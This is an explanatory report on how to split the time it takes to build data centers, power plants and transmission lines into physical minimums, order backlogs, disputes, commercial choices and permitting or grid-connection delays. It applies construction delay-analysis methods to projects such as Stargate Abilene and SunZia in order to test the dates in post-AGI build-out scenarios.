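# Separating Physical Limits from Permitting, Grid-Connection and Other Institutional Delays in AI Build-Out Scenarios

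## How large projects get built, and why their delays need sorting

A large industrial project, such as a factory, a power plant or a data center, takes time to build partly because of the physical work. Concrete has to harden, crews have to lay cable, and a turbine takes months to make. The rest of the time between choosing a site and starting operation is spent waiting for an agency to issue a permit, a grid operator to finish studying a connection, a court to rule, or a manufacturer to fill earlier orders. The finished project's dates show only the total time.

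How that sum divides now matters in practice to people who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them expect factories, power plants and data centers to be built in months once AI can do most human work. To judge such a forecast, a reader has to know which part of today's timelines better technology could shorten, and which part would shrink only if a government changed or ignored its own rules.

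### From site to first power

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful project to follow because it has its own gas-fired power plant and outsiders have dated most of its steps. The campus is an AI data center, a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Crusoe is building it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites by satellite, compares the campus's electricity demand to Seattle's. It puts the site's area at more than 450 soccer fields, its workforce at a few thousand and its construction time at around two years.

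| Stage | Who controls it | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Developer, landowner | Early design, first request to the utility |
| Design | Developer and its engineers | Permits, equipment orders |
| Permits | State and local agencies, sometimes federal ones | Design, equipment orders, some site work |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, and its regulator | Nearly everything before full power |
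| Equipment orders | Manufacturers | Permits, construction |
| Construction | Developer and contractors | Grid connection, equipment deliveries |
| Commissioning | Developer, suppliers, tenant | Construction of later buildings |

Developers choose sites largely based on access to electricity. Epoch AI points to Texas and other states in the South and Midwest, where natural gas is easier to get and regulation is lighter, and finds that distance from users hardly matters. But developers may not know where the grid has spare capacity, because utilities treat data about the limits of their grids as sensitive and cannot easily share it, according to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025).

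The project's design then determines which approvals it will need. A rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, so the buildings need liquid cooling. The developer can choose a system that evaporates water or a closed loop that does not. At least six of the seven US Stargate sites will have closed loops, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) links this choice to public concern about water. An on-site power plant avoids some of the wait for the grid, but it needs an air permit if it burns gas.

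Several levels of government issue the permits. Data centers in the United States have historically been a state and local matter, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 report to Congress. State, tribal and local agencies also apply federal statutes such as the Clean Air Act under delegated authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Federal agencies are directly involved when a project uses federal money or land, or when the developer wants to fill a wetland. Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* (2025) explains that any of these can trigger an environmental review, a study of the project's effects that the agency must complete before it decides.

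In August 2024, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene, and Texas approved it in six days, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power projects. The approval was fast because of the type of permit. A major new source of emissions typically needs a major air permit, which involves extensive environmental reviews and engagement with the local community. Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, found that Texas had let Stargate and other data centers avoid that process by first getting minor permits, which usually go to businesses like dry cleaners and auto body shops after minimal review. In New Jersey, by contrast, the developer of a power plant for a Microsoft data center has repeatedly failed to get its minor permit, and Cleanview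 expects a major one to take years, if it is granted at all.

Developers can generally pursue approvals at the same time. The White House gave rough times of four years for a full environmental impact statement and one and a half to two years for a federal wetlands permit. If a project needs both and applies for them on the same day, abolishing the wetlands permit would not shorten the total time. Project stages also overlap in ordinary practice. Giga Energy, a supplier to the industry, gives times for planning, design, permits and construction that add up to between 27 and 60 months, but it puts a whole traditional project at 18 to 30 months. Some steps do have to happen in order. For example, crews cannot string a transmission line until its route is approved.

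Grid connection is harder to classify because a single waiting time covers several kinds of work. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* defines the industry term "time to power" as the time from a developer's first request to when the utility can deliver the agreed megawatts. The national average is four years, compared with 18 to 24 months for the shell of the building. Those four years include engineering studies and regulatory approvals, but also the utility's equipment orders and the construction of lines and substations, so not all of the wait is red tape.

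Crusoe avoided part of this wait by burning gas on site, which meant it had to buy turbines. Lead times, the time between order and delivery, had grown to as long as seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the kind that the US grid mostly relies on. Orders had piled up, though the machines had not become harder to make. Cleanview reports that the three largest manufacturers, remembering the gas bubble of the early 2000s, decided against expanding production much and raised prices instead. Crusoe bought smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines, ten in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. Other developers did the same, and lead times for those turbines grew quickly too.

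Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the second quarter of 2024, before Crusoe had applied for the power plant's permit. The first two buildings started going up in September 2024, with thousands of people working on them around the clock, and twelve months later the company announced that they were operational. That was faster than any other project Cleanview had measured.

The last stage is commissioning, in which engineers test and adjust the power, cooling and network equipment until the site can carry its full load. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, installing the racks and connecting the network. At another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI adds six months to a building's official completion date before counting it as fully operational. Even after it began operating, Abilene went offline for days at a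 time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, which no change in permitting would have prevented.

A project's end date is also hard to determine. Cleanview reported in June 2026 that Abilene's third and fourth buildings, due in March, were still not online, while Epoch AI had estimated in April that four of the eight were operational. Some companies use "operational" for the day a site starts drawing power and others for the day the computers come online, so two honest observers can give different completion dates for the same project. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the campus at 824 megawatts of computing equipment.

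Avoiding the grid may not have saved time overall. Amazon started a grid-connected campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as the Abilene project began. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, the Amazon campus passed one gigawatt in March 2026, well ahead of Crusoe. Crusoe's chief executive has put the company's costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 to 11 billion for an ordinary building without chips. Counting the full length of the grid queue as time Crusoe saved would have been a large overestimate.

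### What a post-AGI scenario assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work that people do, and a post-AGI scenario is a dated account of how the world might change once it exists. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote one of the more detailed ones, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present it as one possible future among many. In the 2028 chapter of its darker ending, a superintelligent AI directs factory construction in special economic zones where "red tape is waived", and by the end of the year the zones turn out a million robots a month. The authors give this robot economy a doubling time of about a year if it had to supply itself, and less because it can trade with the human economy. (A doubling time is the time a growing stock takes to become twice as large.)

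*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, shows where a figure like that comes from. *AI 2027* says it basically agrees with Forethought's treatment of the subject. The note makes two estimates. The first starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half that of its physical capital. Capital that made only more capital would therefore double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself, which is five months if the robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year.

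Forethought rejects the five-month doubling time because of how long construction takes. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks. Forethought expects very large cost penalties for building that fast and thinks it would probably require significant new technology, so it settles on a doubling time of about a year. However, the one-to-two-year figure reflects current conditions and includes both building and waiting. Such figures can vary widely for large data centers. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range in Epoch AI's data from just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation.

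A modest wait can move a scenario's dates a long way. Suppose factories produce new factories fast enough to double their number every year, and then suppose that each new one must sit idle for a further year until an agency approves it. If *r* is the rate at which the working factories produce new ones, *τ* the wait in years and *g* the steady growth rate that results, then

*g* = *r* · e^(−*gτ*)

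If the number of factories doubles every year without a wait, *r* = 0.69. A one-year wait lowers *g* to 0.44 and lengthens the doubling time to about 19 months. After five years there are about nine times as many factories as at the start, compared with 32 times as many without the wait. If builders could apply a year ahead, the wait would barely slow growth. The dates in a scenario therefore depend on which stages are shortened and which can overlap.

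### Better engineering, or a rule nobody enforces

If a scenario has a plant running in six months when it would now take six years, the reason could be that engineering improved or that someone stopped enforcing a rule. The plant looks the same either way, but the two explanations lead to quite different forecasts.

Engineering limits apply equally in every country. Concrete takes time to harden whatever the government's policy, and if a speed-up needs a new way to make turbines, everybody has to wait until someone invents it, though advanced AI might well help with that. Other speed-ups need only a waiver, which is a lawful decision to suspend a rule, shorten the process it requires, or exempt a project from it. One government could grant a waiver tomorrow without any AI, while another might refuse however capable AI becomes.

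The Shackelford County site shows how political such a step can be. Its power supplier held a permit for 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs, when Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in the autumn of 2026. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction was well underway by the time the state issued a new permit on November 19, for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. Nothing about the engines had changed during the pause. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, campaigned on pausing all data center permits again, though she says she cannot stop projects that already have theirs. In New Mexico, the state's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate site in March 2026, an obstacle that better turbines would not remove.

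Rules may also protect people, who can lose that protection when a rule is waived to save time. Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran, lives on a small ranch about 500 yards from the Abilene gas plant. She told Simon that she found out about the project only after construction had begun. The major permit process would have included engagement with neighbors like her, so she could have objected during some of the time that Crusoe saved. The White House assessment, which called for faster permits, also said that the permit processes exist to protect clean air and water and a reliable electricity supply. Many delays protect nobody, such as when an application sits unread for five months. Other rules reflect physical limits, which remain when the rule is waived. For example, a power line is still overloaded if the grid operator skips the study that would have found the problem.

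To tell these cases apart, an analyst first has to sort the delays by what would remove them, because a word like "permitting" covers too many different things. The next steps are to measure each kind of delay in finished projects, allowing for overlap, and to estimate the physical minimum, which is the shortest time a step can take with known technology if every approval is instant and every part is in stock. Part of the time above that minimum is order backlog, which suspending a permit rule does not clear. For the rest, the analyst needs to know which laws let a government suspend the rules, how much time past suspensions saved, and whom they hurt. The analyst can then recompute a scenario's dates with the rules left in force.

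## Sorting a delay by what would remove it

One way to find out what would remove a delay is to imagine removing each obstacle in turn and check whether the project would still be delayed.

### Four questions

The first question is whether the delay would remain if officials and regulators issued every necessary permit and order today. If the project could then proceed, the delay came from an institution, and the analyst can skip to the last question, about what the rule was for. If the project would still be stuck, something else is holding it up.

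The next test is whether unlimited money would remove the delay. It would if a company could act but thinks it would lose by doing so, which is a commercial choice. It would also end a dispute in which several parties could act but disagree about who should pay. A rich buyer can often jump a queue by buying someone else's place in it, but that doesn't increase the number of turbines. In a scenario where everyone is building at once, the analyst therefore has to assume that everyone has unlimited money, not just one buyer.

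Asking whether a delay would remain with unlimited skilled labor shows which part of it AGI could shorten without anyone changing a rule. A post-AGI scenario assumes something close to unlimited skilled labor, since AI and robots can do the work. Labor shortages aren't a separate class of delay, because the missing workers could be at a construction site, in a factory that could run another shift, or in an agency with too few reviewers.

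A delay that remains after all three questions comes from materials and equipment. If the project could proceed with the missing part already in a warehouse, the delay is order backlog, which is time spent waiting for earlier orders to be filled. If the project would still have to wait, for example for concrete to harden, that time is part of the physical minimum.

For delays that an official could end, the last question is whether the hazard or shortage behind the rule would remain if the rule were removed. If so, the rule reflects a physical limit, and waiving it exposes people to that hazard or shortage. If the delay came only from a missing signature, it is purely procedural.

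| Class | What would end the delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical minimum | A new method or material | Concrete hardening |
| Order backlog | More output, or fewer orders ahead | A buyer waiting behind other turbine buyers |
| Rule that stands for a physical limit | A waiver, which leaves the hazard or shortage in place | A study of whether a new customer would overload a power line |
| Pure procedure | A waiver, or an official with time to act | A complete application that nobody has opened |
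| Dispute between parties | Agreement, payment or a ruling | An argument over who pays for a new line |
| Commercial choice | A better expected return, or someone else taking the risk | A manufacturer that will not expand |

### Cases that are hard to sort

In England, a developer with a pond on the site may have to survey it for great crested newts. *Protected species and development*, guidance for local planning authorities from Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser, gives the survey season as mid-March to mid-June. Testing the water for newt DNA extends it only to the end of June. The season for breeding birds is March to August, depending on the species. Authorities can refuse permission if a developer surveyed at the wrong time of year. They should not usually grant permission before the survey is done, because they have to consider the full effect on the species before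 deciding.

The requirement for a breeding-season survey reflects a physical limit, even though the wait would end if every official gave approval. No amount of money or labor can move the breeding season, and if Parliament abolished the survey, the builder could still destroy a breeding pond without knowing it.

Even so, developers don't always have to wait for spring. Some areas have a district licensing scheme, which lets a developer pay toward newt habitat elsewhere instead of carrying out detailed surveys. The government's separate advice on *Bats* requires surveys in the most recent appropriate season, except under one licensing policy. Natural England explains that this policy can allow less survey work if the developer proposes compensation for the worst case. Neither arrangement shortens the breeding season, but the project no longer has to wait for it, although the replacement habitat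 still has to work. A rule that guards against a real hazard can take more time than the hazard requires, so it makes sense to look for such alternatives before treating the whole wait as fixed.

A year of wind measurements looks similar, but mainly the developer and its lenders want this data. Developers typically measure the wind at a site for at least a year, compare the results with decades of modeled weather, and use the relationship to estimate the long-term wind speed. In *Evaluating the impact of inter-annual variability on long-term wind speed predictions*, Borowski, Schwegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of year matters. For each of 12 sites in Europe and the United States, they made a separate long-term prediction from each year's measurements and compared the highest with the lowest. The gap averaged 6.5% of the wind speed and ranged from 1% to 14%, depending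 on the site and the statistical method. Leaving out years with exceptional winds reduced the average to 4.2%. Because the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, wind that is 6.5% faster carries about 21% more power, although a turbine cannot capture all of it.

Neither officials nor extra workers can shorten a year of wind measurements, but a developer with unlimited money could start building at once and accept the losses if the site turned out to be poor. Waiting is therefore a commercial choice, even though the length of a year is physical. Twelve months is also partly a convention, because a single year of data still leaves a large error. Borowski and colleagues found that some machine-learning methods reduced that error. A scenario in which AI-run companies skip the measuring year could be realistic if it allows for some wind farms being built in the wrong places.

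Delays caused by manufacturers' reluctance to expand are harder to classify. For *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom*, McDonnell (2025) interviewed executives whose companies had sold out for years ahead. Bill Newsom, who ran Mitsubishi Power Americas, said that orders in North and South America had grown fivefold between 2023 and 2024 and could have grown sevenfold with enough factory capacity. His company planned to raise production by about 30%. The gas bubble of the early 2000s had left turbine makers with canceled orders, unsold machines and empty factory space. "The two worst outcomes are missing an order, and then overshooting them," Newsom said. According to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, past cycles had also made transformer makers wary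 of adding capacity, even as demand rose.

No official was stopping these companies from expanding. Newsom suggested that long-term supply contracts would make it easier to get shareholders to agree to an expansion, so a customer willing to take on the risk could have removed much of the obstacle. The delay was therefore a commercial choice for the manufacturer, but it is order backlog for a customer at the back of the line who cannot make the manufacturer expand. Contracts would not have removed the whole delay. Tim Holt of Siemens Energy told McDonnell that the industry was also short of workers and specialized components.

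Disputes over cost often arise when a project needs a network upgrade, meaning new lines or other equipment the grid needs before the project can safely connect. Suppose a data center needs a $300 million line that takes three years to build. The developer says other customers will benefit too, the utility disagrees, and they argue before a regulator for two years. Approving the line without deciding who pays would not end the argument, but the developer could end it by paying for the line. The two years are therefore a delay caused by a dispute, while construction would take three years whoever paid. A regulator might also be able to order construction to begin and divide the bill later, which would save the two years without suspending any safety rule.

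### How the class changes with time

A turbine factory already running at full capacity is as fixed a limit for a buyer who needs a turbine this winter as the time concrete takes to harden. The limit is much less fixed over five years, because the manufacturer can add capacity.

Turbine makers have changed their plans since McDonnell's interviews. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* reports that GE Vernova is spending $160 million to raise its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80, and that Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which covers 44 assembly plants, forecasts that the world's annual manufacturing capacity will grow by 35 gigawatts, to 102, by 2030. The three largest companies account for 28 of those 35 gigawatts, and almost all of their growth comes from expanding existing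 plants.

Expanding factories also takes time. Megaproject, a trade publication, reports that specialized equipment for a transformer factory can take two to four years to procure, and that engineers need training to handle custom designs. So the nearly $2 billion that manufacturers have committed to transformer capacity since 2023, according to Power Magazine, will take time to have its full effect. BloombergNEF finds that turbine deliveries are now limited before final assembly, by skilled labor and by the supply of parts such as single-crystal blades, large forgings and generators, so a company that doubles its assembly line may still have to wait for parts.

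Whether the backlog shrinks also depends on new orders. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power put annual demand above 100 gigawatts, three times the pre-pandemic level. BloombergNEF expects factories to be able to make about that much in 2030. The two figures may not count the same machines, but if orders stayed at that level, the planned expansion would roughly stop the backlog from growing and do little to shrink it. Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* that Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035. BloombergNEF warns that the industry could instead end up with too many factories if AI needs less power than expected or if batteries get cheaper.

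Waits can also fall without new factories. Utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small ones that serve a few homes, through 2022 and 2023. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that demand for them then eased and lead times began to fall, while lead times for large power transformers averaged about 150 weeks. The earlier waits for pole-top transformers must have been longer than the physical minimum, since customers' full warehouses would not shorten the time needed to make one.

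Each classification is therefore more useful with a year attached. In *AI 2027*, robots are building factories by 2028. Most of the turbines available that year would come from capacity that manufacturers had already decided to build by 2026, so a scenario should treat that supply as nearly fixed unless it explains how AI built turbine plants faster. In a scenario set in 2033, the shortage depends much more on what manufacturers and their customers choose to do now. Institutions also change, so an agency that cannot find another reviewer this month might be able to double its staff in two years.

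### Long waits and annual limits

Latency is how long one case takes, and throughput is how many cases can be handled in a year. A long latency does little harm to developers who can plan around it. A four-year approval doesn't delay a project if the developer applies four years before needing it, but the developer has to know what to build and where when applying.

Some approvals also expire, which gives developers a reason to start on time but not as early as possible. The National Federation of Builders, a British trade body with an interest in lighter rules, notes that bat surveys are typically valid for 24 months and that local authorities often want results from the most recent season. A developer who surveys three years early will probably have to do it again. One who misses the summer window waits at least seven months for the next survey, by the federation's count, and up to eight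 weeks more for the report.

Developers as a group cannot plan around a limit on throughput. Suppose an agency can approve 50 power plants a year and 100 developers apply each year. After four years, 200 applications are waiting, and a new applicant faces a four-year wait even if each review takes a week. A developer who applies earlier moves up the line and pushes someone else back, but the agency still approves 50 plants a year. If factories are doubling every year, long latency delays each new generation of factories, while a fixed cap eventually stops the doubling.

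The relationship between these quantities is known as Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little. *Fundamental Laws*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, gives it as

*N* = *X* · *T*

where *N* is the average number of requests in the system, *X* is the throughput and *T* is the average time a request spends there. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, present it as a tool for managers, who can use it to work out a waiting time from a count of waiting items. With 200 applications in the system and 50 leaving each year, the average time is four years.

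An analyst can't tell from the law what happens during those four years. Engineers could be studying all 200 applications at once, with each needing four years of work, or the applications could be sitting in a pile. One way to find out is to check whether the wait falls when fewer people apply. It will fall if the applications were sitting in a pile, as it did for pole-top transformers, but it will stay at four years if each application needs that much work.

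GE Vernova's order book gives a rough example. In December 2025, the company told investors that it would end the year with about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract and was on track to produce 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2025). Clearing those orders at that rate would take four years. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the total had reached 116 gigawatts by July, nearly six years of work at the same rate, and that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Little's law describes long-run averages and the backlog was still growing, so these figures give only the time needed to clear existing orders.

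Some of those orders may never lead to turbines being built. About half of the December total were reservations for production slots, and Newsom told McDonnell that he expected technology companies to order machines they would not need to hold a place in line. If many of them cancel, the wait could shrink quickly without any factory producing more. But S&P Global reported in June 2026 that Siemens Energy aims to turn its reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average, which should remove some of the doubtful ones.

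A waiver that cuts a review from two years to one does not help a project that is waiting because of an annual cap, unless the reviewers use the time saved to handle more cases.

### Common mistakes

Many of the errors come from treating a whole waiting period as one kind of delay. A forecaster who counts the entire four-year average wait for US grid power as red tape, and removes it, has assumed that building the substation takes no time.

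The opposite mistake is to treat a whole backlog as a physical limit. In July 2026, S&P Global described delivery times for gas turbines of up to five years. A month later, Penrod (2026), in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reported lead times of three years or more at Siemens Energy. Differences in how turbines are made could hardly explain a gap that large, and most of either wait is spent in line behind other customers. A growth model that uses five years as the time needed to make a turbine will be far too slow in any scenario where more factories are built or orders fall. Setting the wait to zero because AI will be good at manufacturing is also a mistake, since new factories take time to build and equip.

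Broad categories such as "legal constraints" cause the same trouble. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments among the things that even a very capable AI would find hard to change. A regulator could cut some of a trial's paperwork tomorrow, but waiving the months in which patients take the drug and doctors watch for harm would not reveal any sooner whether the drug was safe.

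## Breaking an observed timeline into its causes

An analyst who knows what would end a delay still doesn't know how much earlier the project would have finished without it. A permit can take two years without delaying the project if a transformer takes even longer to arrive. Construction lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades, because when a building is late, the owner and the contractor each want to show that the other caused it and should pay. The specialists they hire have methods for working out how much each event delayed a finished project, and a forecaster can use most of these methods.

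### Rebuilding the schedule

Breaking down a timeline starts with dated milestones. For a power line, these might be the dates when the developer applied to cross public land, the agency published its draft review, the grid study ended and power first flowed. Government notices, permit dashboards and court filings contain many of these dates.

The analyst then works out which steps had to wait for which others. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, sets the finish date. Every shorter chain has some slack, or float, and a delay on that chain affects the finish date only if it exceeds the float.

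In the but-for test, the analyst removes one cause of delay and recalculates the finish date. The difference is how long that cause delayed the project, given everything else that happened. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to construction disputes, lists this among six common methods of delay analysis. It also uses the name "collapsed as-built", because the analyst starts with the actual construction schedule and removes the delay, which collapses the schedule to an earlier finish date.

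*Forensic Schedule Analysis* (Hoshino, Livengood and Carson, 2011), a recommended practice from the cost engineers' association AACE International, explains how to remove delays from a model of a project's actual schedule. Before removing anything, the analyst has to check that the model reproduces the actual dates from the durations and the links between steps. The model also needs links that made no difference at the time. Suppose electricians started pulling wire through building B as soon as they had finished building A. The conduit in building B had to be installed first, but this held nobody up because building A took longer. If the model leaves out that link and the analyst removes a delay at building A, the model will show electricians pulling wire through conduit that is not there yet. Hoshino and colleagues therefore want the analyst to check that crews could have built the collapsed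 schedule, meaning the one left after the delays are removed. For a more thorough analysis, they suggest allowing for the weather on the new dates.

### A 60-month data center

Suppose a data center takes three months to design, after which three chains of work run in parallel. The developer waits 24 months for a permit and then spends 18 months on site construction. The utility spends 36 months studying the grid connection and then 18 months building network upgrades. The transformer arrives 30 months after the developer orders it. Once all three chains are complete, commissioning takes another three months. If *p* is the permit time, *s* the study time and *t* the transformer time, the total in months is

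*T* = 3 + max(*p* + 18, *s* + 18, *t*) + 3

The chains take 42, 54 and 30 months, so the grid connection sets the date and the project takes 60 months.

| What the analyst removes | Total months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 |
| Permit | 60 | 0 |
| Grid study | 48 | 12 |
| Permit and grid study | 36 | 24 |
| Permit and grid study, with a 3-month transformer | 24 | 36 |

The permit and the study take a combined 60 months, as long as the whole project. Waiving both saves only 24 months, because they overlap and the physical work still has to happen. Waiving the permit alone saves nothing, because its chain of tasks had 12 months of float. Cutting the study from 36 months to 24 saves as much time as eliminating it, because the permit chain is then just as long and further cuts to the study don't shorten the project.

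With both waived, the transformer determines the finish date, at 36 months. Its 30-month wait had no effect on the original project, so a forecaster looking only at the original critical path would have concluded that transformers did not matter. The Society of Construction Law warns that this method can bring the finish date forward only as far as the next-longest chain allows. An analyst therefore has to remove delays in combination as well as one at a time, especially in scenarios where a government waives many rules at once.

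The arithmetic also assumes that the utility can start the right upgrades without waiting for a study to identify them. That would be reasonable if AI did the study in a day, but if the study were waived, the utility might spend the 18 months building the wrong line.

### Dividing the blame

To divide the 24 months saved by removing both delays, the analyst must choose a rule, because each delay's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the permit delay first saves nothing, and removing the study delay then saves all 24 months. In the opposite order, each removal saves 12 months. Averaging over the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, assigns six months to the permit and 18 to the study.

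These shares depend on which causes the analyst includes. If the 27 months of excess transformer time count as a third cause, there are six possible orders and 36 months to divide. The permit's share rises to 10 months, the study's rises to 22, and the transformer's share is four. These averages fairly describe a project's history, but they are no use for predicting the effect of a single waiver. Waiving only the permit would save no time, even though its average share is six or 10 months.

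Some forensic methods instead add delays to a schedule that has none. Starting from the 36-month version of the project, adding the permit lengthens it by 12 months and adding the study lengthens it by 24. The but-for test on the finished project gave zero for the permit and 12 months for the study. Two experts could therefore use the same dates, make no mistakes, and still disagree by a year about each delay. Hoshino and colleagues recommend adding delays in the order they occurred and removing them in reverse, but that rule cannot settle this case because both waits began on the same day. Specialists also disagree about the methods themselves. The International Bar Association's *Junk science*, for example, argues that modern after-the-fact versions of time impact analysis, a popular additive method, rarely follow good scientific principles.

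Lawyers call overlapping delays "concurrent" when different parties are responsible for them. In an example from the Society of Construction Law, a contractor's problem will delay completion from January 21 to February 25. A few weeks later, the owner orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from February 1 to February 14. One view is that both parties caused the delay in those two weeks, since either problem would have been enough. The other is that the owner caused none of it, because the contractor's problem was already going to delay completion beyond February 14. The society recommends the second view, and recent decisions in lower English courts support it. Where both parties do delay completion, the society would give the contractor more time, but no compensation for costs that the contractor's own delay would have caused anyway.

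Courts need such rules because they have to decide who pays for the delay. A forecaster doesn't have to assign the overlap to anyone and can report that removing either delay alone would save little time, while removing both would save a lot.

### SunZia, window by window

The but-for test works less well when a project's owners changed the plan halfway through, because there is no single schedule from which to remove delays. Analysts can instead divide the project into periods, called windows, and work out what delayed it in each one. Windows are often a month long, but they can also run between major events. SunZia, a 550-mile power line from New Mexico to Arizona, suits this method. Axios' *SunZia saga offers transmission lessons* (2025) reported that the project "took 15 years to permit", and its dates show what that figure includes.

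| Window | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 to September 2016 | 8 years 3 months | First federal review, Arizona certificate, federal right-of-way |
| September 2016 to March 2020 | 3 years 6 months | New Mexico approvals, redesign |
| March 2020 to May 2023 | 3 years 2 months | Second federal review, new grid studies |
| May 2023 to June 2026 | 3 years 1 month | Construction and commissioning |

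The federal Bureau of Land Management approved the SunZia route in 2015, after seven years of review, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Project Shows Bottleneck Risk in US Clean Energy Shift*. Part of that time went to a dispute with the Pentagon, which objected to the line running so close to a missile range. *SunZia Status*, by the Cascabel Working Group, a local group that follows the project, dates Arizona's certificate to February 2016 and the federal right-of-way to September 2016.

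For the next three and a half years, the developer had federal permission to cross public land. It still needed approval from New Mexico, whose utility regulator turned down its application in 2018 and asked for more information. In March 2020, the developer applied to change the federal route. The Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision, SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2023) says further engineering work had identified changes that would make the line easier to build. Rerouting could also address the military's concerns, solve problems acquiring private land, and reduce the cost of burying part of the line.

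It is hard to say who caused the second review. The developer asked for the changes, and the bureau would have let it keep the route it already had. But the developer had agreed to bury part of the line to satisfy the Pentagon, so some of the reasons for the redesign go back to the first review. It is therefore wrong to count all 15 years as government permitting time or to blame the second review entirely on the developer.

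The last window before construction shows how a mechanical but-for test can go badly wrong. While the bureau was finishing its review, engineers were also studying how much power the line could carry. According to WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, this round of studies began in December 2022, and SunZia reached the final phase of the rating process on May 22, 2023. The bureau had issued its decision on May 16. If construction had to wait for both, removing the federal review and leaving every other date unchanged would have saved no time, because construction would still have had to wait for the grid studies. But the developer had little reason to hurry those studies while the route was undecided, and without the federal review it could probably have started them much earlier.

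Construction was the shortest stage. WECC expected it to end in March 2026, and the Miami Herald's *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (2026) reported in June that the line and its wind farm were fully operational. Even with instant approvals, the project would have needed time for design and about three years of construction at the builders' actual pace.

### Fourteen projects in California

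SunZia is a single, troubled line and may not be typical. *Transmission Project Development Timelines in California* (2023), from the Public Advocates Office, the state's advocate for utility customers, gives average times for 14 grid projects, seven larger and seven smaller.

| Stage | Larger projects, years | Smaller projects, years |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by the grid operator | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Developer's work before applying | 2.4 | 4.0 |
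| State permitting | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Construction | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 11.7 | 10.3 |

The stages mostly follow one another, so adding up their durations makes more sense here than it did for the data center. State permitting takes 29% of the total for larger projects and 22% for smaller ones. If the state had approved every application the day it arrived, the average project would still have taken about eight years.

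For the larger projects, construction was the longest of the four stages, although the office concludes that physical construction took a comparatively short time. The construction stage includes final engineering and procurement, so some of those 4.2 years may be order backlog. The developer's stage also combines different activities, namely engineering, business planning and the environmental analysis that the state requires with an application. Some of the dates are forecasts, because not every project was finished when the office did its analysis.

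### Biases in the records

Start dates are often arbitrary. SunZia's second federal review ended with a decision in May 2023. It took 38 months counting from the developer's first request in March 2020, 29 months from an updated application in December 2020 (the start date used on the Federal Permitting Dashboard), and 23 months from the bureau's formal notice in June 2021. The start of the original process is also uncertain, because Senator Heinrich's office dates it to 2009, a year after the developer applied.

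Different start and end points can also make two averages look contradictory. The Niskanen Center puts the average federal permitting review for a transmission line at 4.3 years. Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) cites an Energy Department study of more than 30 lines in which getting every necessary permit took about ten years. Both can be right, since a line may need several permits from different governments. The R Street Institute's *State Permitting Challenges* notes that the effect of permitting is hard to separate from that of planning and of deciding who pays. It also finds only a weak relationship between a line's length and the time it takes to complete. That suggests stringing wire doesn't usually determine when a line is finished, although the relationship could also be weak because crews can work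 on several parts of a long line at once.

Projects can also be delayed after they receive their last permit. *How Grid Projects Get Stuck* (Ansolabehere, Bergquist and colleagues, 2024) includes a case study of a line through Maine that had all its state and federal approvals by 2021. A referendum and lawsuits then held up construction until the summer of 2023. According to the study, this line and two others each took roughly 15 years to reach construction, but Massachusetts only asked for bids in 2017, so the 15 years must start well before this particular project did.

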